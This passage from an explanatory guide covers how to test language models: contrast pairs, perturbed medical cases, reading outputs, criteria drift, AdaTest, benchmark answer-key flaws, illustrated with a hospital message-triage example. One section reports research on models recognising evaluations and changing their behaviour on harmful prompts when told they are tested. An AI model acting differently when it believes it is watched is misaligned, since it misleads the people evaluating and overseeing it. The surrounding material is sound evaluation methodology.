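| Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
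| Whom or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| What follows from a passage in a new situation? | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The models lost more points than the people on every task, so harder or faulty examples can't easily explain the whole drop. Such examples may explain part of it on the third task, where the people lost 6.8 points.

Most changes took an expert one to three minutes each, so 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours. Examples for grammatical analysis took about 15 minutes each, because the experts had to reanalyze every sentence. At one to three minutes per message, a nurse could write 100 altered messages in two to five hours.

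Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's outputs while writing the changes, since the set would reflect that model's peculiarities. Kelly and colleagues instead kept only questions that some model had failed. This finds faults faster but makes the failure rate harder to interpret. Testers can also take ideas from failures they have already seen, as long as they remember how they chose the cases.

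A contrast set can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because nobody can write every input close to the original.

### Two contrast pairs for the hospital

The hospital needs pairs in which the label should stay the same and pairs in which it should change. This timestamp pair tests whether the model relies on the sending time:

| Message | Sent | Expected label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "My chest feels crushed and my left arm has gone numb" | 2:10 a.m. | Urgent |
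| "My chest feels crushed and my left arm has gone numb" | 11:00 a.m. | Urgent |

The recovery pair keeps the time fixed and changes the meaning. It comes from a nurse's observation that a thank-you message can mention chest pain.

| Message | Sent | Expected label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The chest pain has gone since my operation" | 11:00 a.m. | Routine |
| "The chest pain has come back since my operation" | 11:00 a.m. | Urgent |

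Different faults show up on different pairs:

| Rule the model follows | Timestamp pair | Recovery pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent if sent at night | Urgent, routine: fails | Routine, routine: fails |
| Urgent if the chest is mentioned | Urgent, urgent: passes | Urgent, urgent: fails |
| Urgent if the patient describes a current danger | Urgent, urgent: passes | Routine, urgent: passes |

A model that labelled every message urgent would also pass the timestamp pair and any number of similar pairs, but it would fail the recovery pair.

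Whoever changes the timestamp also has to change everything that depends on it. If the hospital's system adds "Our office is now closed" to messages that arrive at night, a copy dated 11 a.m. that still has that line could not be a real message. A model that relies on the time might also pass the test, because the line still shows that the message came at night.

### Edits that change the right answer

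An edit meant to preserve the correct label can change it unnoticed. Suppose the hospital wants to check that small differences in age don't affect the model's label, and has a program vary the age in "My daughter is 6 years old and has a temperature of 38.5". If the program changes "years" to "weeks", the message becomes urgent, because a baby that young with a fever needs to see a doctor quickly. If the answer key keeps the original label, a model that correctly labels the new message urgent will be marked wrong.

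Yoon and colleagues ran into this problem with the word "never". Calcutta is a right answer to "What is not the capital of India?" but a poor one to "What is never the capital of India?", since it was the capital until 1911. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna check 126,756 pairs, and it rejected 21,708 (17%). Most of the rejected pairs failed because the negation also changed the question in some other way, and 84% of those used "never".

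Such checks are sometimes wrong too. Three of the researchers judged 240 of the pairs themselves. All three agreed on whether the negation had kept the rest of the meaning in 77% of the pairs, and the model's answer matched the majority's in 85%.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) generated altered versions of 100 school mathematics problems and checked them in several ways.

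1. A language model writes several versions of a problem, following instructions for one type of edit, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or inserting irrelevant sentences.
2. An automatic check confirms that the quantities needed for the answer are still there.
3. For most types of edit, a language model checks that the new text still implies the original.
4. A language model judges whether the edit did what it should, for instance whether the inserted sentences really are irrelevant.
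5. For most types of edit, a program measures how much of the text changed. It files the problem under that amount, even if the instructions asked for a larger or smaller change.

Some edits deliberately made a problem unanswerable, and a language model had to confirm that these problems had no answer. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed the checks. The checks removed the rest, more than one in five, for breaking Golsefid's own rules. Golsefid notes that people have yet to review a sample of the results, so some faulty problems may remain.

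The type of edit greatly affected the scores of the four models tested, all now old. The strongest, o4-mini, was right on 98% of the original problems. On a scale that gives more weight to larger changes, it scored 0.97 on paraphrases and 0.87 on problems with contradictory instructions. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini and two of the others detected it only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. A test set made up only of paraphrases and typos would have missed these failures.

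Kelly and colleagues relied more on people. They kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people solved its original question, which left 251 families. An audit then removed 115 of these because of ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, grading problems or variants that changed the task. So many may have had faults because the selection favored questions that models fail, and a question with a wrong answer key looks like one of those.

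Gardner and colleagues advised against automating edits that change the right answer, because a program that could make them would usually have to be able to do the task already. Language models can now do many such tasks, so writing the edits is easier than it was in 2020. The hospital still needs a person to check them. A nurse who hasn't seen the original message or the expected label could label each altered message, and the hospital could set aside any pair where her label differs from the expected one.

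### Medical models and the way patients talk

Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, applied contrast pairs to a task close to the hospital's. Senior clinicians wrote 240 cases, each in a clean version and an altered one. There were six kinds of alteration, with 40 cases each:

- adding 30–50% of irrelevant material
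- putting medical terms into patients' words, such as "I've been throwing up blood"
- having the patient contradict the medical findings
- adding distress, such as "I am absolutely terrified"
- telling events out of order
- changing the patient's sex, age or place of residence where this should not matter.

The seven models performed similarly on the clean versions. They identified between 92.5% and 95.0% of the relevant facts, and five of them judged urgency correctly in 39 of 40 cases. Their results differed more on the altered versions. The two middle columns of the table give the share of initially correct judgements that each model reversed.

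| Model | Reversed in patients' words | Reversed when the patient contradicts the findings | Inconsistent across patient groups (of 40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 27.3% | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 5.1% | 5.9% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% | 10.3% | 4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.1% | 15.0% | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.1% | 27.3% | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained further on medical text | 29.4% | 50.0% | 13 |
| Qwen, compressed | 2.6% | 5.3% | 6 |

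In one case, blood tests pointed to liver disease caused by alcohol. GPT-5 made that diagnosis on the clean version but dropped it when the patient firmly denied drinking. The answer key is correct only if the denial doesn't change the right diagnosis. Deciding this takes medical judgement, because a denial is some evidence, though weak against such clear blood tests.

The model with further medical training did worse than the same model without it. This is one model trained in one way, so medical training may not have this effect in general. The result is still a good reason to test a specialised model instead of assuming it is safer.

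The compressed model reversed the fewest judgements about urgency, and this stability looks real, because it had judged urgency correctly in 39 of 40 clean cases and reversed only one judgement. Shen and colleagues regard its low rates as deceptive, because it became much worse at extracting relevant facts once the text contained irrelevant material. They are right that a low reversal rate can hide a weak model, since a model that gives the same answer whatever the input never reverses anything.

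All the cases came from clinicians at one institution. A language model scored the answers, though its scores agreed well with clinicians' on a sample. With 40 cases per alteration, only the large differences are informative. The gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek under contradiction had a p-value of 0.039.

### Realistic inputs

Shen and colleagues' altered cases are closer to real messages than the clean cases are, but clinicians still wrote them. Real patients can write in ways doctors don't expect, as the colloquialisms in the Medicaid study showed.

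Goldfarb and colleagues believe that a test set made entirely of polished expert questions will miss important failures, though they offer no measurement to support this professional opinion. They use questions that people really asked, keeping the original wording as far as possible, and add expert-written questions about rare situations. A language model then fills the remaining gaps and writes companion questions for controlled comparisons.

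Written inputs can also give away the answer by their form. If a nurse writes long, detailed urgent messages and short routine ones, a model can pass by counting words. The hospital can check for this by training a simple model to separate urgent messages from routine ones using only features such as length and punctuation. If the simple model does much better on the test messages than on real ones, the nurse should rewrite some of the test messages. The hospital can use the same method to check whether the nurse's messages differ from patients' messages overall.

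Altering a real message avoids much of this trouble, because both copies keep the patient's spelling and tone.

### Models that recognise a test

For the small model that sorts messages, an unrealistic input is just an input from another domain. A language model that drafts replies to patients may also recognise from such an input that it is being tested, and behave differently.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models about each one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the scale used for the X-ray models, where 0.5 is guessing. Within each of the three companies' families, the newest model did best, so models released since may well do better.

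The researchers asked the models whether the conversation had spontaneous phrasing, an informal tone and reactive follow-ups. They also asked whether the person making the request already seemed to know what a good response would look like. These questions suggest possible cues, but the study doesn't establish how much each cue contributes.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise, and Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Some evidence suggests that models register the difference without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real-use prompts using the internal activity of six open models, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. This doesn't establish that the models use the difference when they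 respond.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested behaviour directly by adding a short note before each otherwise unchanged prompt. Compared with a note describing ordinary use, a note announcing a scored safety evaluation moved the behaviour measured on harmful prompts by 13.8 points. A note saying that responses were logged to improve the service moved it by only 2.5 points. These figures are averages across four models and six languages. Few tests are labelled so openly, so subtler cues may have a smaller effect.

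The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from records of real use. Li and colleagues describe a technique that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, in which testers remove the assistant's last reply from a real conversation and have the new model write its own.

The earlier replies still come from an older model, and their style can affect the result. Li and colleagues had models replace up to the last nine messages in such conversations and then judge whether each conversation came from a test. Conversations that had started with a Claude model still looked more like real use than those that had started with GPT or Gemini models, whichever model judged them. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the tested model's own family.

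The hospital could build its tests for the reply-drafting model from messages that nurses have already answered. It would have to remove the patients' names first and should replace them with invented ones, because a message signed "[NAME REMOVED]" is easy to recognise as test material.

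## Reading model outputs and revising the tests

The hospital's requirements, altered messages and contrast pairs are all based on what its staff imagined a model might get wrong. Staff rarely imagine everything, so the first version of the tests usually misses some failures and marks some good outputs as bad. Someone has to read the model's outputs to find these mistakes.

### Why the first version is rarely right

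A model can score well on a labelled sample and still make many errors on the full collection. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to search 3,149 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software projects, for six kinds of argument about whether a project was doing well. On 120 emails that two experts had labelled, the model's F1 was between 0.74 and 1.00. One researcher then read 60 passages of each kind that the model had marked in the full collection and found that 8% to 54% of the marks were wrong, depending on the kind of argument.

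This is partly because the researchers had picked test emails rich in real examples. Where real examples are rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the passages the model marks. But reading the outputs also revealed two recurring mistakes. The model marked passages that did not fit the written definition, such as those where a writer mentioned being a project's mentor without commenting on the mentoring. It also marked debates about whether a rule should count, when no one was applying the rule to a project.

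The researchers described both mistakes in the instructions for a second model call that rechecked each mark, and F1 rose by 0.04 to 0.25. They had read only passages the model marked, so this audit couldn't find arguments the model had missed.

### One round, step by step

1. Sample outputs. Take some at random, to see what is common, and some from situations where a failure would do the most harm.
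2. Read each input and decide what a good output would be, then read the model's output.
3. Note what is wrong in free words. "Ignored the last sentence" is more useful than "inaccurate".
4. Group the notes that describe the same fault.
5. Turn each group into a requirement and new inputs. Include inputs that would expose the opposite fault, in case someone later overcorrects the model.
6. Run the model on the new inputs.
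7. Regrade the earlier outputs under the revised requirements, including the outputs that passed.

Grouping matters because a fault that looks accidental in one output may turn out to recur across many. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that explains immune cells to a young child as soldiers with microscopic guns. The paper's software splits outputs into fragments, labels what each fragment does, and groups similar fragments from different outputs, so a reader can see how often the war imagery recurs. Ten practitioners who used it to check an automatic grader found 48% more cases where the grader contradicted itself or their own judgement than they did with overall scores and written explanations. The experiment measured how well people find a grader's mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence about how well they would find a model's.

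*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) points out that if outputs get a score from 1 to 5 instead of a pass or fail, the grader has to group the faults and also compare the groups to learn what separates a 3 from a 4. The resulting rules have to cover every input.

A language model can help sort notes, but letting one derive the criteria from the outputs is risky. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), a study of nutrition advice, a language model read some answers and added the criterion that a response should explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index. A dietitian who read the same answers added the criterion that a response should not use the term "glycaemic index" at all.

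### How many outputs to read

If a failure occurs in a share p of outputs, a random sample of n outputs contains it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of outputs with the failure | Seen at least once in 100 | Seen at least twice in 100 | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 99% | 96% | 59 |
| 2% | 87% | 60% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 9% | 598 |

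The third column matters because readers easily dismiss a single odd output. The formula assumes that the reader recognises every failure. If a failure occurs in 2% of outputs and the reader overlooks half of those cases, the chance of noticing it in 100 outputs is only 63%.

Reading 100 random outputs is therefore a good way to find common failures but not rare ones. Targeted sampling finds rare failures much more reliably if someone suspects where they occur. Suppose a failure affects 0.5% of the hospital's messages, all among the 5% that mention a change of medicine. It then affects 10% of those messages, and reading 50 of them would reveal it with a probability above 99%.

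### Criteria drift

Reading outputs also changes the reader's idea of what a good output is. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a program that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, as code or as instructions to another language model. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with the user's marks.

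Nine practitioners who had built on language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each. The researchers supplied a task, which eight of the nine participants kept. In this task, a model had listed up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, with a sentence about each one. It was instructed not to list hashtags. Participants could look through all 100 outputs, but some stopped grading after ten.

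Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had required every listed item to be a proper noun and at first marked any output with an exception as bad. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of these two also marked outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

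Some criteria had been ambiguous from the start. One participant took "no hashtags" to mean that the model should not list Nike if the tweet said "#Nike", while another accepted "Nike" as long as the model dropped the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # character and so matched only the second participant's grades.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully define their criteria before judging outputs. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and both found this useful. Another, who had chosen criteria first, said the program should make everyone look at 20 examples beforehand.

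The study shows that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is. Even if the nine participants were a random sample of practitioners, five out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 21% to 86%. But they had volunteered in response to a call about this very problem. Most were also grading someone else's task, and people may have firmer criteria for their own work. The researchers doubted that criteria would settle after an hour or two of grading, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs. They compared this to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. Their argument is plausible, but nobody in the study graded for long enough to test it.

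### Later evidence on drift

Szymanski and colleagues had five dietitians and five mathematics teachers write criteria for three requests in their own field, then read three answers to each request and revise or add criteria. Ten people who had used services in these fields did the same. All the groups kept producing criteria after reading the answers, so drift isn't confined to software developers grading an unfamiliar task.

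Some of the new criteria filled real gaps. When an answer about losing weight recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule against both. Others seemed to copy features of the answers. One dietitian asked for a bulleted list of foods after seeing answers with bullet points. Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about how easy an answer was to understand; afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2. Criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions fell from 2.6 before to 0.6 new or revised ones afterwards. The answers had drawn the dietitians' attention to other things, which doesn't mean they had abandoned their earlier criteria about follow-up questions.

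Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is real drift or something closer to overfitting, in which criteria become too closely tied to a few outputs. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, then check them for errors and omissions afterward if time and money allow. They didn't test whether either set of criteria led to better grading. Their advice is compatible with Shankar and colleagues' finding, because a first draft can be valuable even if it is later revised. The hospital should keep a dated copy of that draft so that it can later tell how the criteria changed after the experts saw outputs.

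People's standards for model answers can also drift over months, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The votes ran from May 2023 to August 2024 and compared pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and, for the same pair, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among the same voters over time. In 2024, however, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start.

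Visitors may have been asking harder questions, which the records can't show because they don't include the requests themselves. But this is unlikely to explain most of the monthly rise, which fell only to about 1.6 points after adjusting for the language, subject and rated difficulty of the requests.

Fixed reference items can separate a change in the standard from a change in the model. Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 seemed to get significantly worse. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift in the standard from pairs that didn't include the model in question, then subtracted it. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) took the same approach with scientists who rated research ideas in two waves, using a set of control ideas as the fixed reference.

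The hospital can do this on a small scale. Suppose nurses approve 80% of the reply-drafting model's replies in March and 74% in June. If in June they also regrade 50 of the March replies, mixed in with the new ones, and approve fewer of them than before, their standard has probably risen. Chen and colleagues add that a higher standard can be legitimate, since people's needs may have grown, and suggest reporting results under both a fixed standard and the current one.

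### Criteria that loosen to fit the model

People became stricter on Chatbot Arena, whereas the two participants who changed their criterion from "all" to "most" proper nouns became more lenient. Leniency is the greater danger for a test set, because a team that keeps adjusting its criteria to fit the model's outputs will eventually have a set that the model passes.

Relaxing a requirement is sometimes justified. If readers of the list don't mind an occasional common noun, "all" was too strict from the start. But if the only reason for the change is that the model often breaks the rule, the requirement should stay, and the team should decide separately whether to accept the failure. The team can check whether the reason for a change would still hold if the model had behaved differently. They can also have someone apply the new criterion to the inputs without seeing the model's outputs.

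### AdaTest

Finding failures by reading a random sample is slow, and a language model can speed up the search. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, in which a language model proposes test cases and a person decides which are valid and where to look next.

1. The person starts a topic with a few tests, each made up of an input and an expectation about the output.
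2. The program shows about seven of these tests to a language model (GPT-3 at the time), which writes between 25 and 150 similar ones.
3. The program runs them on the model under test and sorts them by how badly that model fails.
4. The person reads the top few, rejects those with a wrong expectation, and files the rest under topics.
5. The accepted tests become examples for the next batch, so the proposals move towards inputs that are both valid and hard for the model.

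One user was looking for negative restaurant reviews that a Microsoft service would classify as positive. The service gave "This is not good" a 0% chance of being positive. A few suggestions later, it gave "I didn't think the pizza was any good" 28%, and then "I didn't think the eggs were very good" 94%.

Ten people with a background in machine learning, given eight minutes per task, found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, the template method. Another 24 people, with no technical background, looked for acceptable political statements that a content filter would flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many with AdaTest as they did by writing statements and watching the filter's score change. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may have helped. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for at most a factor of 2.5, which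 would still leave a fourfold improvement.

Failures per minute is an imperfect measure because a search that builds on earlier failures can return many versions of one fault. The researchers removed near-duplicates. They also describe a translation tester who found failures across 30 subjects with AdaTest, while all the sentences the tester had written unaided covered 15.

The political statements also showed the value of choosing the right testers. Participants wrote some statements for their own side and some while pretending to be on the other. People who held the views in question accepted the pretenders' statements about half as often as the sincere ones. The hospital's nurses may be similarly poor at guessing how patients at another hospital would write.

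Ribeiro and Lundberg also trained the model further on its failures to fix them, then searched for failures again. The second search matters because a fix can create a new shortcut. One model had labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After the first fix, it labelled those correctly but also labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. Further rounds found and corrected such mistakes.

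### Bugs that remain after debugging

In their repair experiments, Ribeiro and Lundberg kept searching a topic until new failures became hard to find, which took about three or four rounds on average. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, tested whether that was long enough. They used a new method, CoDev, to search six topics on which AdaTest users had already debugged a model that detects duplicate questions. CoDev quickly found about five more kinds of bug in each topic.

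CoDev trains a second, small model only on the examples a person has labelled for one topic. A language model then writes inputs on which the small model and the main model disagree, and the person says which model is right. The answer either corrects the main model or makes the person's own rule more precise.

CoDev started from the AdaTest examples, so the experiment doesn't establish that CoDev would have found more bugs from scratch, or that further rounds of AdaTest would have missed the bugs CoDev found. It does show that failures that are hard to find with one method can be easy to find with another.

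Repairing a model on one topic can also make it worse on another. Khani and Ribeiro took two topics that seemed likely to conflict, added examples of the second, and looked at 50 sentences from the first where the model's answer had changed. With examples from AdaTest, 24 answers went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. With examples from CoDev, 7 went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. A team that repairs a model therefore has to rerun its old tests as well as the new ones.

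### SpuriVerse

The same approach can produce a published test set. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that answer questions about pictures rely on shortcuts. They started from mistakes GPT-4o had made instead of guessing the shortcuts.

1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. They asked GPT-4o whether a misleading feature could explain each mistake, which left 1,717. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these.
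3. For each one, they generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it. If the model had called a sunny scene rainy because someone held an umbrella, for example, they made sunny scenes with and without umbrellas.
4. They kept the question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the feature. This left 124 shortcuts.

The last filter is fairly lenient, because thirty points is a difference of only three pictures out of ten. A model that ignored the feature and was right half the time on both groups would still show such a gap by chance about 13% of the time, and each question could pass with any of three models. Because of the human review, chance probably doesn't explain most of the 124, but it may explain some.

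The set can also serve as training data. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on generated pictures for some of the shortcuts. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 78% on original questions about shortcuts absent from that training. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81% to 67%, which testing only the shortcuts would have missed.

### Unfair comparisons

A set built from one model's failures is biased against that model. Suppose models A and B each fail on 10% of the hospital's messages, independently. If a tester collects 100 messages on which A fails, A scores 0% on them and B scores about 90%, although the two models are equally good.

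SpuriVerse shows this bias in practice. The table gives the accuracy of five of the fifteen models tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Original questions, all GPT-4o mistakes | Generated pictures with the same shortcuts | Ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
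| LLaVA 1.6 | 15.3% | 31.5% | 72.6% |

GPT-4o tied for last place among the fifteen models on the original questions but came third on the generated pictures. Ranking the models by the original questions alone would put it level with LLaVA 1.6, which was much weaker on the other two measures. The generated pictures are easier, so a higher score is unsurprising, but that alone wouldn't move one model from last place to third.

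The bias can also make other models look better than they are. Ribeiro and Lundberg developed tests about immigration against Microsoft's service, then ran them on Google's, which passed them all. One more round of suggestions found that Google's service labelled "I am an immigrant myself" as negative. Amazon's service then passed the enlarged set, but one more round found failures there too. All three services had a similar fault, but different sentences exposed it in each.

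Pooling failures makes the comparison fair only between models that contributed to the pool. With 100 failures from A and 100 from B, both would score about 45%. A third model that also fails on 10% of messages, independently of the others, would score about 90%. To compare all three, the hospital could use the failures to learn which themes to test, then write or collect new messages on those themes without running any model. It could keep the original failures to check whether later versions of the same model have improved.

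### One round at the hospital

Suppose a nurse takes 100 random messages from the second hospital, decides on a label for each under the hospital's four requirements, and then looks at the model's labels. The model is wrong on 21. Her notes fall into three groups:

| Message and model's label | Nurse's note | Outputs | Change to the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sorry to bother you, but one side of my face has gone numb": routine | Patient is being polite, model relaxes | 5 | New requirement: adding an apology does not change the label |
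| "Can you renew my inhaler and move my appointment? I've used it twelve times today": routine | Danger comes after a dull request | 4 | New requirement: moving a danger sign within the message does not change the label |
| "I've had a headache since yesterday": routine | The model is right and our rule is silly | 12 | Narrow the fourth requirement |

Under the fourth requirement, a message is urgent if facts it leaves out could make it urgent. The hospital's managers adopted this rule with "My chest feels tight" in mind, but nearly every complaint leaves out something that could matter. The nurse proposes to limit the rule to messages that mention a symptom on the doctors' list of danger signs, which includes chest tightness but not an ordinary headache.

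This change makes the model look better, so it needs a check. The nurse's reason is that she could not call back everyone with a headache, which would be true whatever the model did. A second nurse, who has not seen the model's labels, labels the affected messages and agrees with the first. The managers, who made the original decision, approve the new wording.

The nurse adds "Sorry to bother you" to 20 urgent messages that the model labels correctly, and the model then labels six of them routine. She also adds the phrase to 20 routine messages, and none of those labels changes. She includes these so that a future model that treats every apology as an emergency would fail. She moves the important sentence to the start of the four messages with buried danger signs, and the model now labels all four urgent. Both faults are real, and the hospital has new tests for them.

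Finally, the nurse regrades all 100 original outputs. The 12 headache-like cases are now correct, but three vague messages that the model correctly labelled urgent under the old rule are now false alarms. The number of mistakes falls from 21 to 12, and accuracy rises from 79% to 88% without any change to the model. If she had regraded only the failures, she would have counted 9 mistakes. If the hospital later compared a new model's 88% with the old model's original 79%, it would mistake the effect of the rule change for an improvement in the model.

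### When to stop

Each round costs the time of people who have other work, and several signs suggest that another one is no longer worth it.

- A fresh random sample produces no new group of notes. If none of 100 outputs shows a new kind of failure, all the unknown kinds together probably affect fewer than 3% of outputs, because a 3% failure would stay hidden in such a sample only about 5% of the time.
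- Revisions to the requirements no longer change many earlier grades.
- The remaining disputes are about what the right answer is. In a small trial of CoDev, four users went through five to seven rounds, and all of them reached cases where they could no longer say what the model should do. Reading more outputs won't settle such cases, so somebody has to make a decision.

Whether 3% is low enough depends on the harm. The hospital could stop testing at that point for awkward wording in drafted replies. It should keep testing for missed emergencies, but with urgent messages instead of random ones, because most random messages don't describe an emergency the model could miss.

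Having trouble finding new failures is a weaker sign, because CoDev found bugs in topics that had already been debugged. The hospital should have someone else do the last round of reading, preferably a nurse or receptionist from the second hospital, who knows how its patients write.

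## How far human judgement can define a correct solution

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. It may be a person, a program, a proof checker or a later outcome, and the lack of a reliable one is called the test oracle problem. For a question like "is this message urgent?", the oracle is usually a person, such as a nurse, or an answer key that people wrote earlier. But answer keys contain errors, experts disagree, and people approve wrong answers that look right. They may also fail to recognise a good answer they didn't expect.

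### Errors in the answer key

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used from 2024 as a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem comes from a real repair to an open-source program. The model gets the unrepaired code and a description of the fault, and has to write its own repair. The answer key is a set of tests, small programs that run the repaired code and check the result. Most of the tests come from the developers who made the original repair.

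To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and it kept 500. When progress slowed at a score of about 80%, OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of the 138 problems were seriously flawed, mostly because their tests rejected fixes that worked.

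In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so working fixes that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. In one case, the developers had fixed three faults together, but the description covered only one.

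OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, but that rate does not apply to all 500 problems in the set, because it audited ones that a strong model often failed, and a faulty test can cause a failure. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16% of the full set. The overall rate is higher if any of the other 362 problems are flawed, and some may be, since a model can pass an unfair test by guessing the name the test requires.

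Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how many problems in the full set have tests that are too strict. They showed two language models each problem's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct repair would pass. Both models answered no for 117 of the 500 problems, or 23%. On problems whose status was already known, the pair had flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. If r is the true share of overly strict problems, then

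0.89r + 0.04(1 − r) = 0.234

which gives r ≈ 0.23, so the two kinds of error roughly cancel. The known problems were fairly clear cases, though, and the models may do worse on borderline ones.

Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the tests of flagged problems, then regraded 2,186 repairs that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Some of the repairs that passed are probably wrong, because looser tests also let bad repairs through. When the researchers applied the same loosening to problems that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed repairs passed.

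### Audits of the successor

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in place of Verified. It later audited that set too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) published a repaired version in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, after 23 engineers had spent 404 hours on it.

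| Audit | Problems | Who judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 often failed | At least six engineers each | 59.4% flawed |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Verified | All 500 | Two language models | 23% too strict |
| OpenAI, Pro | All 731 screened, 286 reviewed closely | Language models and a researcher | 27.4% broken |
| OpenAI, Pro | The same 286 | Five engineers each | 34.1% of the 731 broken |
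| Aggarwal and Hu, Pro | All 731 | Two language models | 35% too strict |
| Dan and colleagues, Pro | All 731 | Language models and engineers | 66% repaired or removed |

The 66% is not comparable with the other figures, because for 223 of those 480 problems the only specific change was to the files that run and read the tests. Dan and colleagues found tests with unstated requirements in 141 problems, or 19%, compared with Aggarwal and Hu's 35%. The auditors used different standards for when an unstated requirement is unfair and when it can reasonably be inferred. Even the lowest of these figures is large compared with the few percentage points that often separate leading models.

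Tests can also be too weak. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which, on average, 7.8% of the repairs that passed Verified's tests were wrong. Stricter tests can bring back the original problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that added tests to Verified. The project's researchers found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 problems were tied to the behaviour of the original repair, and had to revise or remove them.

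### How a wrong key can favour the worse model

Suppose 5% of the hospital's 2,000 held-out labels are wrong. A model that is always right would score 95%, because its answers on those 100 cases would be marked wrong. A model that reproduces the 100 labelling errors would be marked correct on them, so it could score higher than the perfect model while being right less often.

| Model | Right in fact | Agrees with the key |
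| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 2,000 (100%) | 1,900 (95%) |
| Wrong on 160 messages, including all 100 with a wrong label | 1,840 (92%) | 1,940 (97%) |
| Wrong on 160 messages, unrelated to the key's errors | 1,840 (92%) | 1,756 (88%) |

The case in the second row could easily arise if the same night staff labelled both the training and the held-out messages, because the model would learn their habits. Something similar happened with Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model produced that name in its written reasoning, using information it had learned about the program's later releases. A better programmer who had never seen the original repair would probably have failed those tests.

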